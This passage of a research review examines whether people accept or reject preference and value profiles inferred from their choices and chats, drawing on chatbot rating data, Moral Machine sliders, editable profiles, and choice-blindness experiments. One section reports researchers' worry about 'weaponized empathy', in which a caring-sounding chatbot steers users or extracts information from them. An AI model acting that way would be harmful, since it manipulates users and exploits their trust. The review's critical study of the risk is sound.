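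If people's stated priorities match their ratings, those who care most about safety should give a larger bonus to safe answers. Testing this requires a measure of how safe an answer is. Chen and colleagues tried three kinds of measure for each attribute:

- **A text feature.** For safety, they counted cautionary words and phrases such as "be careful" and "risk". For factual content, they counted numbers and capitalised words.
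- **A mixture of text features.** They combined twelve features, including length, in whatever proportions best predicted how people perceived the attribute.
- **The chatbot's reputation.** They averaged other participants' ratings of how well that chatbot's chosen answers did on the attribute.

The researchers calculated how much a stronger priority added to the bonus for an attribute, with both in standard units. With single text features, it added 0.08 rating points, which was indistinguishable from zero. With mixtures of features it added 0.42 points, and with reputations 0.93. The same people could appear to have some self-insight or none, depending on how the researchers measured the attributes.

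The text features were mostly poor measures of what people perceived. After accounting for the other features, the number of cautionary phrases was almost unrelated to how safe people thought an answer was. A system that measured safety by those phrases might describe a safety-minded user as not caring about safety. The user would reject that profile because the system had labeled a count of cautionary phrases "safety".

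Even the best match was small, an extra 0.93 when ratings within a conversation typically ranged over 52 points. Reputations also describe a chatbot across many answers, and chatbots with good reputations on one attribute usually had good ones on the rest.

Chen and colleagues set out four explanations for a weak match between stated priorities and ratings, which can overlap. Their results bear on each of them:

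| Explanation | What it predicts | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Limited self-insight | The match stays weak even with good measures and reliable individual weights | The match improved with measures based on perception, and individual weights were unreliable |
| Poor measures | The match improves as measures get closer to what people perceive | It was weakest for text features and strongest for reputations |
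| Averaging or general quality | Reputations match better because they average many ratings, or because some chatbots are better at everything | The match shrank but remained after removing general quality, and averaging may still contribute |
| Changing context | Weights depend on the request | Length counted for more after longer messages and in controversial conversations |

The person is at fault only in the first explanation. The results give it little specific support but don't rule it out, because the measures remained imperfect and the weights unreliable. The evidence for attribute-specific priorities is stronger. When the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong reputation, such as a priority on safety with a reputation for creativity, the average effect fell from 0.93 to −0.06, a difference that general quality alone would not have produced.

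### What people say about length

Length was more strongly associated with ratings than any other text feature. An answer one standard deviation longer than the alternatives received about 5.6 more points, after accounting for the other features and for which chatbot wrote it. But the survey had no question about length, and people's relative priorities among the seven attributes didn't indicate how much it mattered to them.

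Their comments were more informative than the survey. People who asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave less weight to length, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The pattern also held when Chen and colleagues used only comments from earlier conversations, so people weren't just describing the ratings they had already given. The detection rules missed roughly four in five requests for shorter or longer answers, but the ones they caught still contained information the survey lacked.

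This is evidence that people can have insight into a concrete feature of their choices. A person who says "I value factual answers" may not be able to work out from that how much they reward length, but they may still know that the answers are too long. If their profile lists "prefers long answers", their objection should count for more than their general statement about facts.

Participants also rated their reasons for choosing an answer. These ratings closely followed how well they thought the answer did on the same attribute, but were only weakly related to the measured text features. This is consistent with people describing their impression of an answer rather than identifying what caused it. But participants gave both ratings together after the conversation, so some of the agreement may come from reporting the same impression twice.

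### Real differences that are hard to measure

People in PRISM differed in what they rewarded. Chen and colleagues estimated an average weight on answer length of 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people prefer shorter answers, other things being equal, and a profile with the average weight would wrongly describe them as preferring longer ones.

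Identifying those people is much harder than estimating how many there are. Participants had a median of six conversations. When the researchers split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately for each half, the average correlation between the halves was 0.02. Their simulations produced similarly low correlations even when the simulated people had real, stable differences. Six conversations are therefore too few to learn much about a person's self-insight from whether their profile matches their own account.

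The same problem limited predictions. A model trained on everyone's ratings correctly ordered 65.8% of pairs of answers in held-out conversations. Adding a person's stated priorities didn't detectably improve its accuracy, nor did adding weights learned from their other ratings. The most helpful personal information was the person's comments, which raised accuracy by 0.13 percentage points, or about one more correct pair in 800. A better model of everyone's ratings, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points, or about one more in 90.

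The second improvement came from learning what most people like, so it is no reason to dismiss a particular user's objection.

Chen and colleagues discuss two other studies with similar results. PRISM-X brought back 530 of the original participants two years later and found that training a model on an individual's preferences was only marginally better than training it on everyone's. LiteraryTaste asked 60 readers about their tastes and had each choose one text from each of 100 pairs of creative texts, but their stated tastes were of limited use for modelling their choices. Collecting more choices from each person may make the fitted weights more reliable, but it can't correct a mismatch between what readers mean by their stated tastes and what researchers measure in the texts.

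## Studies that show people the profile inferred from their choices

Most participants in the kidney and chatbot studies never saw the weights that researchers had fitted to their choices, so they could not object to them. When a system shows people their profile, they can correct it trait by trait. Researchers can then test whether people prefer the corrected profile and whether it predicts their choices better. People can prefer the corrected profile even when it predicts their choices no better than the original.

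### The Moral Machine's sliders

The largest set of corrections comes from the Moral Machine. Four months after the site opened, Awad and colleagues added an optional survey that visitors could take after making their 13 choices. One part had nine sliders for stating how much each dimension should count. For example, the age slider ran from a baby to an elderly person, and its midpoint meant valuing both equally. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the visitor's preference, based on their choices.

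Awad, Dsouza and colleagues published the results in 2020 in their reply to Bigman and Gray. More than 99% of the people who saw the sliders moved at least one of them, a total of 585,531 users.

That result can overstate how much users rejected their profiles, because nine sliders gave them nine chances to disagree. If users had been content with each slider 60% of the time, independently of the others, 99% of them would still have moved at least one.

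The number of users who moved each slider also varied, from 190,862 for the least-adjusted slider to 581,496 for the most-adjusted. About two-thirds of users therefore left the least-adjusted one alone. The reply doesn't identify either slider. When nearly everyone moves the same slider, the page's design or a poor method of estimating that dimension is a more likely cause than half a million users each disagreeing with their estimate.

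Moving a slider can also refine a value instead of rejecting it. If the site estimated a preference from only the two questions that targeted it, the slider could start only at either end or in the middle. Someone who would spare the young nine times out of ten would then have to move the age slider off "always", even though they agree that they favour the young. Awad and colleagues also don't report telling users that the starting positions were estimates of their values, and a user who didn't know that would just have been answering a question.

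The final slider positions are more informative than the number of moves. Four preferences were strong in both the choices and the sliders: saving humans over pets, saving more lives, saving the young, and saving pedestrians who cross legally. Four others were weak in both: the preferences for women, fit people, pedestrians over passengers, and not swerving. The most common slider position for these was equal treatment.

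Social status was the exception, because users' choices favoured high-status characters but on the slider they mostly wanted equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices reveal an implicit bias, and that users "would probably be unhappy if this bias was actually acted on". That would fit the third explanation of a rejection, a bias the person does not endorse. But users may also have wanted to seem fair. Awad and colleagues raise this problem about Bigman and Gray's survey and concede that it can affect other methods.

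The difference between status and the weak preferences is partly one of degree. On gender, too, participants' choices favoured women on average, while the most common slider position was equality, but the gap was just small enough for Awad and colleagues to count it as agreement.

People who adjust a given starting value tend to stay too close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Since the sliders started at estimates based on people's choices, anchoring would keep their final settings closer to those estimates than their actual views are. The agreement on the strong preferences is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and the disagreement on status is stronger evidence. The preference for equal treatment does not come only from sliders that started in the middle and stayed there, because Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the users who had moved the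 relevant slider.

All these results describe the group. Suppose that half of the users moved the gender slider from "always women" to the middle, and the other half moved it from "always men" to the middle. The average position would stay the same, although every user had corrected their profile. Finding out how often individual profiles were wrong would require comparing each person's starting and final positions, but the published charts show only the final ones.

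The users were also unrepresentative. The study's *reporting summary* (2018) describes the sample as self-selected, and about 70% of users were men. Those who took the survey made much the same choices on average as everyone else, but they may have felt differently about their results. The site invited users to "help us better understand" their decisions, and anyone who felt misunderstood had a particular reason to accept.

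Awad and colleagues didn't test whether the corrected positions predicted a user's later choices better than the original estimates. Such a test would have been hard to interpret, because users might choose differently after seeing their results. The researchers worried about this, so they repeated their main analysis with only each user's first completed session, and the averages barely changed. But if a user rejects "favours men" and then deliberately saves women in the next session, the new choices will match the correction whether or not it was right about the old ones.

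### Turning weights into statements

Wojtowicz and colleagues designed an experiment to measure both endorsement and prediction. Participants could correct the system's inferences after every choice, and the researchers checked whether the corrections improved its predictions.

People can only correct a weight if they know what it refers to, so the researchers used a language model to find named dimensions. They gave it 100 pairs of options from a domain, such as films, and asked for five reasons why someone might choose each option. The model grouped the 1,000 reasons into about 50 themes and condensed the most common into ten dimensions. Each dimension has a name and a description of its low and high ends. "Emotional depth", for instance, runs from minimal character development to rich emotional resonance.

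The language model then compared pairs of options on each dimension, choosing, for example, which of two films was funnier. It compared every pair twice, once in each order, and the researchers kept only the consistent results. They used a Bradley–Terry model to turn these results into a humour score for each film, then looked for the combination of each film's 4,096 numbers that best reproduced the scores.

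This procedure produced dimensions such as moral integrity, privacy and financial prudence for dilemmas, and humour, suspense and visual spectacle for films. None of the film dimensions covers the cast or the director, so someone who chooses films by their actors will not find their real reason among the ten they are shown.

The researchers recruited 450 people for the dilemmas and 449 for the films. Each person made 20 choices, picking either the more "ethical or understandable" of two actions or the film they would rather watch "right now". In two of the three conditions, three statements appeared after each choice, such as "You value tradition adherence" or "You aren't into action intensity".

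The statements covered the three dimensions on which the two options differed most, and their wording depended on the size of the difference. For films, the wording had five levels: "prefer to skip", "aren't into", "are indifferent to", "like" and "love". A person who picked a slapstick comedy over a war drama might read that they love humour, even if they only wanted something short. One group could affirm or remove each statement, and another could change its level. A third group made choices without seeing any statements.

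The statements describe a general taste but are inferred from a single choice, so people's responses may show how they see themselves without showing why they made that choice. A person who loves comedies might confirm "You love humour" even though they picked the film for its lead actor. Another might remove the statement because they rarely watch comedies, even though they chose this film for its jokes.

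### How edits enter the model

The system combines a person's edits into a second profile, $\bar{\theta}$, with one number for each dimension $k$. In the affirm-or-remove condition, the number is

$$\bar{\theta}_k = \frac{z_1 v_1 + z_2 v_2 + \dots + z_{T_k} v_{T_k}}{T_k}$$

Here $T_k$ is the number of statements about the dimension that the person saw, $v_i$ is the value of the level in the $i$th statement, and $z_i$ is 1 if the person affirmed that statement and 0 if they removed it. In the re-rating condition, the system averages the levels the person selected, then rescales the whole profile to the same overall size as the weights fitted to the choices alone.

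The final weights $\hat{\theta}$ are a compromise between the choices and the edits:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar{\theta}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry fit. Here $u_t$ contains the differences between the two options on the named dimensions, $y_t$ is the option the person picked, and $\sigma$ converts one option's lead in score into the probability that it is picked. The second term is the standard penalty on large weights. The third, which statisticians call a prior, penalises weights for departing from the edited profile, and $\mu$ sets how strongly the edits influence the fit.

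Edits influence the weights most where the choices provide no information. In the quiz where women always cross on green, the choices fix only the sum of the two weights, and the standard penalty splits a total of 2 into about 1 each. If the user keeps affirming "You value crossing legally" and removing "You value saving women", and the total stays at 2, the researchers' settings for dilemmas ($\mu = 2$, $\lambda = 0.01$) give weights of 1.7 for crossing legally and 0.3 for saving women.

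The corrected profile then predicts that the user will save men on green over women on red 80% of the time, compared with 50% under the original profile and a true figure of 88%. The user's edits therefore recover most of the information that a separating question would have provided, had the quiz asked one. Even with very little trust in the edits ($\mu = 0.01$, $\lambda = 0.001$), the prediction would be 78%, because the choices provide no evidence against them.

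The same calculation applies to a user who is wrong about themselves. If the user actually cares only about saving women and not about the signal, the same edits still produce 80% when the true figure is 12%, and no one could detect the mistake from the recorded choices.

### What the edits changed

Before testing the edits, the researchers checked whether the named dimensions helped predict choices by comparing them with the same number of random directions through the 4,096 numbers. They fitted each model to 19 of a person's 20 choices and predicted the one left out, repeating this for every choice. Predictions from the named dimensions were more accurate than those from the random directions by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. The named dimensions also predicted at least about as well as the ten unnamed directions that captured the most variation between options, so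 making the profile readable didn't reduce its accuracy.

After the 20 choices, each participant saw two bar-chart profiles of the named dimensions side by side, one that included their edits and one based only on their choices. Without being told which was which, they rated which was more accurate on a six-point scale. Comparing two profiles is a more demanding test than judging one. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), all three participants generally agreed with profiles learned from their behaviour, but people can agree with a profile whose "broad strokes" would fit many others.

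Each participant also rated one prediction from each model, again on a six-point scale. In the table below, positive numbers favour the edited profile, and an asterisk marks a result statistically indistinguishable from zero.

| Domain and type of edit | Change in accuracy, tuned settings | Change in accuracy, live settings | Preference for edited profile | Difference in prediction ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
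| Dilemmas, affirm or remove | +4.5 points | +1.8 points | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, re-rate | +2.3 points | +1.1 points* | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, affirm or remove | −0.7 points* | +0.1 points* | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, re-rate | +2.6 points | +0.5 points* | +1.37 | +0.52 |

The two accuracy columns differ in how much weight the model gave to the edits. The live settings produced the profiles and predictions that participants saw. The researchers later tuned the settings on four-fifths of the participants and measured accuracy on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested on everyone. For dilemmas, the tuned models almost always gave the edits less weight than the live ones had.

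The gains are small. With 20 choices per person, even the largest improvement, 4.5 percentage points, means predicting about one more choice correctly.

The improvement could also be somewhat inflated, because participants edited statements that depended on the option they had just picked. Wojtowicz and colleagues don't specify whether they left out those edits when predicting the same choice. If they kept them, some of the improvement would come from using a choice to predict itself. Any such effect was probably modest, since it should also have raised accuracy for films in the affirm-or-remove condition, where there was no gain. People who have just said they love suspense may also pick suspenseful films to be consistent, which would make their edits look more accurate than they were.

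### Preferring a profile that predicts no better

In the affirm-or-remove condition for films, accuracy didn't improve under either group of settings, but people clearly preferred the edited profile. Under the tuned settings, the results vary so little that an accuracy gain of more than about one point is unlikely.

Re-rating appears to have worked better for films, with a gain of 2.6 points, but participants never saw the tuned profile with that gain. They judged the live profile, which gained half a point, a difference that could be chance. For the profiles people saw, only one of the four conditions combined a reliable gain in accuracy with a preference for the edited version. The preferences were strongest for films, where neither live profile had measurably improved.

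People may have liked the edited profile because it repeated what they had just said. Each person had responded to 60 statements, and the live settings pulled the profile strongly towards those responses. Someone who had changed "aren't into" to "love" every time suspense came up would prefer the chart with suspense near the top. That preference would show that the system had recorded their edits, but not that the edits were correct.

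The ratings of individual predictions are harder to explain in this way, because they concerned new pairs of options. Participants rated the edited model's predictions higher in all four conditions. Where possible, the researchers chose pairs on which the two models disagreed, which may explain why people preferred the edited model's predictions even though its accuracy was not measurably higher. If the models disagreed on one pair in 20 and the edited model was right on 60% of those pairs, its overall accuracy would be only one percentage point higher.

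However, participants saw the predicted choice before making their own, and each rated only one prediction per model. The researchers also favoured pairs on which one of the models was very confident. If that was usually the edited model, the selection would have given it an advantage.

Participants who never edited anything rated predictions from the named dimensions well above those from the random directions, by 1.46 points for dilemmas and 2.17 for films. They had no edits to recognise, and the model they preferred was more accurate. So people can notice a large difference in accuracy, but this doesn't explain why they preferred a profile that was no more accurate than the alternative.

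The edits might also have been right without improving the predictions. Wojtowicz and colleagues simulated people with known weights who edited honestly but slipped about one time in ten. With the live settings, their edits improved accuracy for dilemmas by 3.7 points in the affirm-or-remove condition and 5.7 in the re-rating condition. For films, the improvement was only 1.2 points in both. These figures each come from just 50 simulated people, but they suggest that even truthful edits might have had little effect on the film predictions. The researchers also found that edits helped less as the model saw more choices.

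Confounding could also hide a correct edit, but it probably isn't the main explanation here, because the named film dimensions were largely independent. The other nine accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in humour, the most predictable dimension. Confounding with an unlisted factor, such as the cast, remains possible.

A simpler explanation is the wording of the film question. Participants chose what to watch right now but edited statements about their tastes in general. Someone who loves demanding historical dramas may still want a comedy after a long day, so a profile edited to describe their general tastes accurately could still predict that evening's choices badly.

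The type of edit may have mattered too. Suppose a fan of action films picks a quiet film for some other reason and reads "You aren't into action intensity". Removing the statement sets their preference to zero, as if they were indifferent to action. Only people who could re-rate the statement could say that they love action. This fits the finding that re-rating worked better for films, but for dilemmas the simpler affirm-or-remove edits improved accuracy more.

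A follow-up could separate these explanations by waiting until people had forgotten their edits, then asking them to make decisions for which the inferred and edited profiles predict different choices. They would decide before seeing any predictions. If the edited profile predicted their choices better, they had corrected an error. If it predicted them no better but people still preferred it, they were probably endorsing their self-description.

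### A learned model or one's own rules

*WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019), an earlier project, gave people much more information before asking them to choose between two models of themselves. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that takes surplus food from donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. They wanted an algorithm for choosing which organisation gets each donation that reflected the views of staff, donors, recipients and volunteers.

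Each participant first answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation. The organisations differed on factors such as travel time, size, local poverty and the time since their last donation. The researchers fitted weights to these answers using a model closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. In a second session, participants wrote their own rules, giving points to each factor, and tested them on a few cases. Thirteen participants then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their learned model.

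Finally, participants answered 50 new questions as a test. A researcher showed them graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y, and went through every case where the models gave different answers from each other or from the participant. Participants then picked the model they thought better represented their beliefs, and only afterwards learned which was which.

Ten of the 15 people picked the learned model and five picked their own written rules. Among the 14 people with test results, the learned model predicted better for ten and the written rules for three, with one tie. On average, the learned models matched 83% of the answers and the written rules 78%.

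In this study, the model that people more often endorsed was also more often the better predictor, but participants had just seen where each model went wrong, which the film participants had not. The study was also small, and Lee and colleagues decline to draw general conclusions about which kind of model is more accurate.

The two models weren't independent either. In the first questions, one volunteer sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing rules, the volunteer decided that size shouldn't matter, then tried to apply this when answering the new questions. The retrained model learned from choices that the rules had already influenced. For many participants, it was also the last model they had built, so it may have won because it was more up to date.

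Four of the five people who kept their own rules thought those rules were better at balancing what mattered and leaving out what didn't. Some people disagreed with patterns in their learned models, such as consistently favouring larger organisations. The learned models could only use straight lines, while the written rules often had steps, so some of these objections may have been to the model's shape rather than the value behind it.

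The fifth person, from one of the recipient organisations, rejected a model that matched 45 of his 50 test answers (90%), while his own rules matched 38 (76%). He distrusted both the model and the answers it had learned from, because he believed policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions. Showing him the model's accuracy couldn't change his mind, since accuracy only measured how well the model reproduced the answers he distrusted.

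A member of staff faced the same conflict and made the opposite choice, picking the model learned from her comparisons over the rules she had written. Comparing realistic organisations made her think about daily operations, especially travel time, while writing rules led her to emphasise poverty and income. She liked the rules as a way to push herself beyond operational thinking, but chose the model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice.

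## Interviews about profiles inferred from conversation and behaviour

Participants in the food-donation project knew they were answering questions about their priorities. People also reveal their priorities in conversations they have for other reasons, and a language model can use those conversations to build a profile. With this approach, nobody has to choose between two bad options, but the evidence is less complete because some of a person's values may never come up.

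Researchers have tested profiles inferred from conversation and behaviour on only about 20 people at a time. A result of 65% from 20 people has a margin of error of about 21 percentage points, so these studies can't establish how often the profiles are wrong. But the participants explained at length why they accepted or rejected a trait, and researchers can't learn those reasons from the position of a slider.

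### A month of chatting

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) asked 20 people, mostly in their early twenties, to chat for about a month with Day, a chatbot that played a human friend. Participants sent it 159 messages on average. Day's main instructions didn't mention values, but a second language model planned each session, and one version of its instructions included a question about the person's "core motivations, fears, values". The chats may therefore have revealed more than ordinary small talk would.

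Participants also filled in a questionnaire by Schwartz that covers 19 values. They rated 57 statements, such as "It is important to them to be wealthy", from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, then used each person's chats to answer the same questionnaire on their behalf.

In the interviews, participants first explored a graph of the topics they had discussed with Day. Eighteen of the 20 agreed that it represented their values accurately. But one student pointed out that if she kept talking about her job, Day's impression of her would come only from her job.

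Participants then read answers to five questions that a model had written in their voice. Participants had written three of the questions themselves, as things they would ask a potential friend. Each question had four unlabelled answers, and participants rated each answer from 1 to 6 for how much it sounded like them. On the participants' own questions, answers based on their chats averaged 4.8, those based on their questionnaire scores 4.6, those based on random scores 3.7, and those written to be the person's opposite 2.3.

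The random answers scored slightly above the middle of the scale, partly because some were general enough to suit almost anyone. People can also agree with a description without rejecting its opposite. One participant gave both the chat-based answer and its opposite a 6 because "they're not contradictory".

Finally, participants compared two charts of their values, one from their own questionnaire answers and one from the model's. The model had matched their answers exactly 30% of the time and come within one point 64% of the time. Two people answering at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. Accuracy varied a great deal between values:

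| Value | Exact match | Within one point | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 46% | 79% | 0.41 |
| Humility | 29% | 59% | 0.48 |
| Self-direction (forming one's own ideas) | 38% | 75% | 0.01 |
| Tradition | 19% | 54% | 0.15 |
| Face (protecting one's public image) | 19% | 51% | 0.07 |
| Power through wealth | 22% | 49% | 0.11 |

The last column is 0 if the two sets of answers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 if they agree perfectly. For self-direction, the model's answers were within one point of the participants' answers three-quarters of the time, but agreement on this measure was no better than chance. Most participants probably rated self-direction highly, so the model could come close by predicting a high rating for everyone, without detecting who cared about it more.

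The model also tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition and power, although Yun and colleagues don't report by how much on average. They suspect it learned this bias in training.

Topics missing from the conversations may also have contributed. One PhD student rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5, but the model, answering for him, rated it 2 because the subject had never come up. People may also rarely discuss tradition or power with a friendly chatbot.

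### Blaming the model or doubting oneself

When participants compared the charts without knowing which was which, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their own answers. As with the edited film profiles, they may have preferred it because it matched what they had already said about themselves, so this doesn't show which chart is more accurate.

Participants could then read the model's reason for each answer. Some blamed the model for the differences. One had rated being wealthy a 5, but the model rated it a 2, citing a cheap kebab he had eaten for lunch. He found the connection "super forced". A café worker had rated caring for nature a 6, but the model rated it a 2, and he was surprised that his talk about meditation hadn't counted.

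In other cases, the model's scores reflected something real about the participant but got the motive wrong. A business analyst had told Day that she existed as if she were embarrassed to exist, and the model gave her a 6 for wanting never to be shamed. She had given herself a 3, because she didn't really care what other people thought of her. Another participant had playfully psychoanalysed Day and enjoyed provoking reactions. The model gave him a 5 for wanting power over people, but he said he was only curious.

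Other participants doubted their questionnaire answers instead. A marketer and an engineer realised that they had misunderstood some of the questions, which doesn't mean they had changed their view of themselves. A Korean participant thought that people from her country tend to choose answers in the middle, and said she might be more opinionated if she took the questionnaire again. When a system's profile conflicts with questionnaire answers, the answers may be wrong.

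A historian who had given caring for nature a 5 thought the model's 2 fairly described how little she was doing for it. She could accept both scores because her own described how much she cared.

The PhD student thought that a wish to be rich "kind of leaks through in my chat", and that the model sometimes described his real position better than he had. He also accepted the low score on national security after reading the model's explanation: "I just don't think about it." But not mentioning a subject to a chatbot is weak evidence of not caring about it. Yun and colleagues see his deference to the model as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement. We can't tell from the interview whether the explanation corrected his view of himself or led him to disown a value he held.

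By the end, 13 of the 20 participants believed that AI can understand human values, while only seven believed that it can have them. Some of the 13 may already have believed it, and all of them had just spent a long interview looking at detailed and often flattering evidence of the system's abilities. Their answers are therefore a better measure of how convincing the demonstration was than of how well the model understood them.

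### Weaponized empathy

Yun and colleagues worry that companies could exploit this kind of trust. They use the term "weaponized empathy" for a chatbot that sounds caring and understanding while its makers use it to steer people or extract information from them. They argue that people can often recognise manipulation by another person because human motives such as money and status are familiar. A manipulative friend also has a reputation to lose. But a chatbot's objectives are hidden in its training, and users can't tell from its explanations whose interests it serves.

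On this view, an accurate profile can be more dangerous than an inaccurate one. A profile showing that someone dreads disappointing people could be used to help them say no, or to sell them things by making refusal feel unkind. The study didn't test whether this happens, and participants imagined the worst cases in interviews. But 17 of the 20 were worried about companies building value profiles, including some who were impressed by their own.

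As a partial remedy, Yun and colleagues want explanations to leave more room for disagreement. A chatbot could ask for the user's own view first, then give reasons for and against its inference. This would have helped the PhD student, who saw a fluent case for the low score and none for the high one.

### Seeing the evidence behind a trait

Evidence can also help people find mistakes. In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) built a tool that infers values from people's existing chats with friends, family and colleagues. Eighteen participants uploaded 79 chat histories. A language model rated each conversation on ten of Schwartz's values, and the tool combined the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship. Someone might appear independent with a colleague and deferential with their mother, and the researchers treat neither profile as the real person.

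The model could record "no data" when a conversation wasn't relevant to a value. In early tests without this option, models gave low ratings to values that people hadn't discussed, much as Gemini had done with national security.

Before seeing their profiles, participants answered up to ten questions about whether they showed more of a value towards one person or group than another. Their non-neutral answers matched the direction of the tool's result 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers asked only about the largest differences the tool had found for each person, so agreement on smaller ones may be lower. They also acknowledge that people can't settle disputes about very small differences, where the tool might have detected something the person had never noticed or might have fitted noise.

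Participants could click a score to see the conversations behind it and the model's reasons. One woman was surprised to score highly on self-direction with her boss, until she reread their messages and saw how much freedom her boss gave her. Another participant found some results "completely opposite" to his earlier answers. After reading the conversations, he couldn't dispute the reasoning and said he hadn't been thinking of all those exchanges when he answered.

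The same evidence gave other participants good reason to disagree. The model had interpreted one man's effort to finish a group task as concern for the group, but he said he "just wanted to get things done". Another participant scored low on universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) in chats with his mother. When he opened the conversation behind the score, he found that the model had taken a joke literally.

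Sometimes the transcript itself was misleading. One exchange contained threatening religious language that made sense only to people who had seen the accompanying pictures and knew an inside joke about *The Exorcist*. In other relationships, the important conversations took place by phone or in person. One participant said he valued achievement far more than his chats suggested, so he could reject the low score as a description of himself even if it described his messages accurately.

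Reading the conversations also clarified what a label meant. One woman's score for security reflected cautious requests for permission in one work relationship and concern about data privacy in another, so without the messages she would have been comparing two different things.

Several participants who found an error in one conversation still thought the overall differences between their relationships were plausible. People can therefore reject an explanation without rejecting the score. If they are asked only whether a trait is right, their answers don't show which of the two they reject.

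Clicks leave out even more context than messages do. In the three-person trial of *Elicitive User Interfaces*, a tool learned over a few days how people liked to be asked about their preferences. One participant responded to only about half of its prompts but found it reassuring to have them. Each person's own history was only slightly better than everyone's pooled history at predicting which prompts they would act on. All three wanted sliders to adjust their profiles themselves. With so few people, the trial is useful mainly as an example of how someone can ignore a feature and still want it.

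### False inferences and unwelcome ones

Most of these objections concern whether a trait is true. Monteiro, Park and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, also asked whether people wanted a system to infer it. They built a tool that draws inferences from a person's ChatGPT history and showed 18 regular users the results. The inferences were broader than a value profile, covering identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals.

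The 18 participants rated 215 inferences. They considered 166 accurate and were mostly comfortable with them, but 14 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. These proportions may not hold for ordinary inferences, because participants had picked half of the inferences for standing out and the rest were those the tool rated most sensitive. ChatGPT itself may also make different inferences from the tool's.

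| Reaction | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate and uncomfortable | 22 of 215 | A detail from a job advert that the user had pasted in, treated as a fact about the user |
| Accurate but uncomfortable | 15 of 215 | An inference from legal records, related to gender identity |
| Accurate but not useful for the system to know | 23 of the 166 accurate ones | A description of how the user makes plans |

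The first two rows contain 37 uncomfortable inferences, of which 15 (about two in five) were accurate. A system that treated every sign of discomfort as a correction would often discard accurate inferences.

People were less comfortable with intrusive inferences when they were also surprised by them, giving these an average comfort rating of 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for intrusive inferences they had expected. When the system inferred that she might be socially isolated, one participant said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected the system to infer this from her conversations.

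Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.8 when the AI company would use it to improve future conversations, 2.6 when advertisers would use it, and 2.3 when outside tools would use it to act on the person's behalf. People can therefore accept one use of an inferred trait and object to another without changing their minds about whether the inference is true.

People wanted different controls for different kinds of inference. They wanted to correct or withdraw false ones. One woman wanted to tell the chatbot that something she had asked about once was not a habit. Some were content for the system to keep accurate but private inferences if it restricted who else could use them. Others wanted inferences from a temporary task to expire when the task ended, or wanted the company to ask before sharing anything with a third party.

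### Objecting to the inference itself

Some participants thought the system shouldn't have drawn certain conclusions at all. They had typed the messages to get help with a task and didn't regard that as permission to build a lasting description of them. One had brainstormed for a course on acting for business, and the tool inferred an interest in acting. Another used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family or emotions, even if the information was accurate.

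Monteiro and colleagues suggest showing people each new inference with the messages it was based on, and letting them accept or reject it before the system uses it. They concede that reviewing every inference would take effort, and that a general rule, such as never inferring anything about relationships, would block some inferences that people want.

The five explanations of rejection given at the start all assume that the person disputes either that the trait describes them or that they endorse it. Here the person may accept that the trait describes them, endorse it, and still want it removed. Such a rejection is a decision about privacy and isn't evidence about their values. In the film experiment, removing a statement such as "You love suspense" was counted as evidence of indifference to suspense. If someone removed an accurate statement to keep it private, that rule would replace a true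 description with a false one.

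## Experiments on whether people's verdicts can be trusted

When someone says "that's me" or "that's not me" about a profile, the answer is useful only if it depends on whether the profile is accurate. Researchers can seldom check this with real profiles, because nobody knows for certain which traits are accurate. So psychologists knowingly give people false feedback.

### Defending a choice one never made

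In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005), 120 people looked at 15 pairs of women's faces and pointed to the face they found more attractive in each pair. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. Three times per person, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

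People noticed 13% of the swaps at once, and at most 26% counting those they reported afterwards. They missed swaps between dissimilar faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Johansson and colleagues called this failure to notice "choice blindness". People explained choices they hadn't made with as much detail, emotion and confidence as choices they had made. Some of their reasons fit only the face they hadn't picked, though a few described the one they had.

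A preference between two strangers' faces may not matter much to anyone, so Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9, then to read some answers aloud and explain them. Before the reading, a slip of paper glued to the page came away, which replaced two of the statements with their opposites. Someone who had agreed that the state should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

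People corrected about 47% of the reversals, typically saying that they must have misread the question. But 69% accepted at least one of their two reversed answers, and 53% argued for the opposite of their original view clearly enough that three independent raters agreed they had done so. People caught more reversals when their opinions were stronger, but they still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very ends of the scale. Those who said they held strong moral views in general were no better at catching reversals than anyone else.

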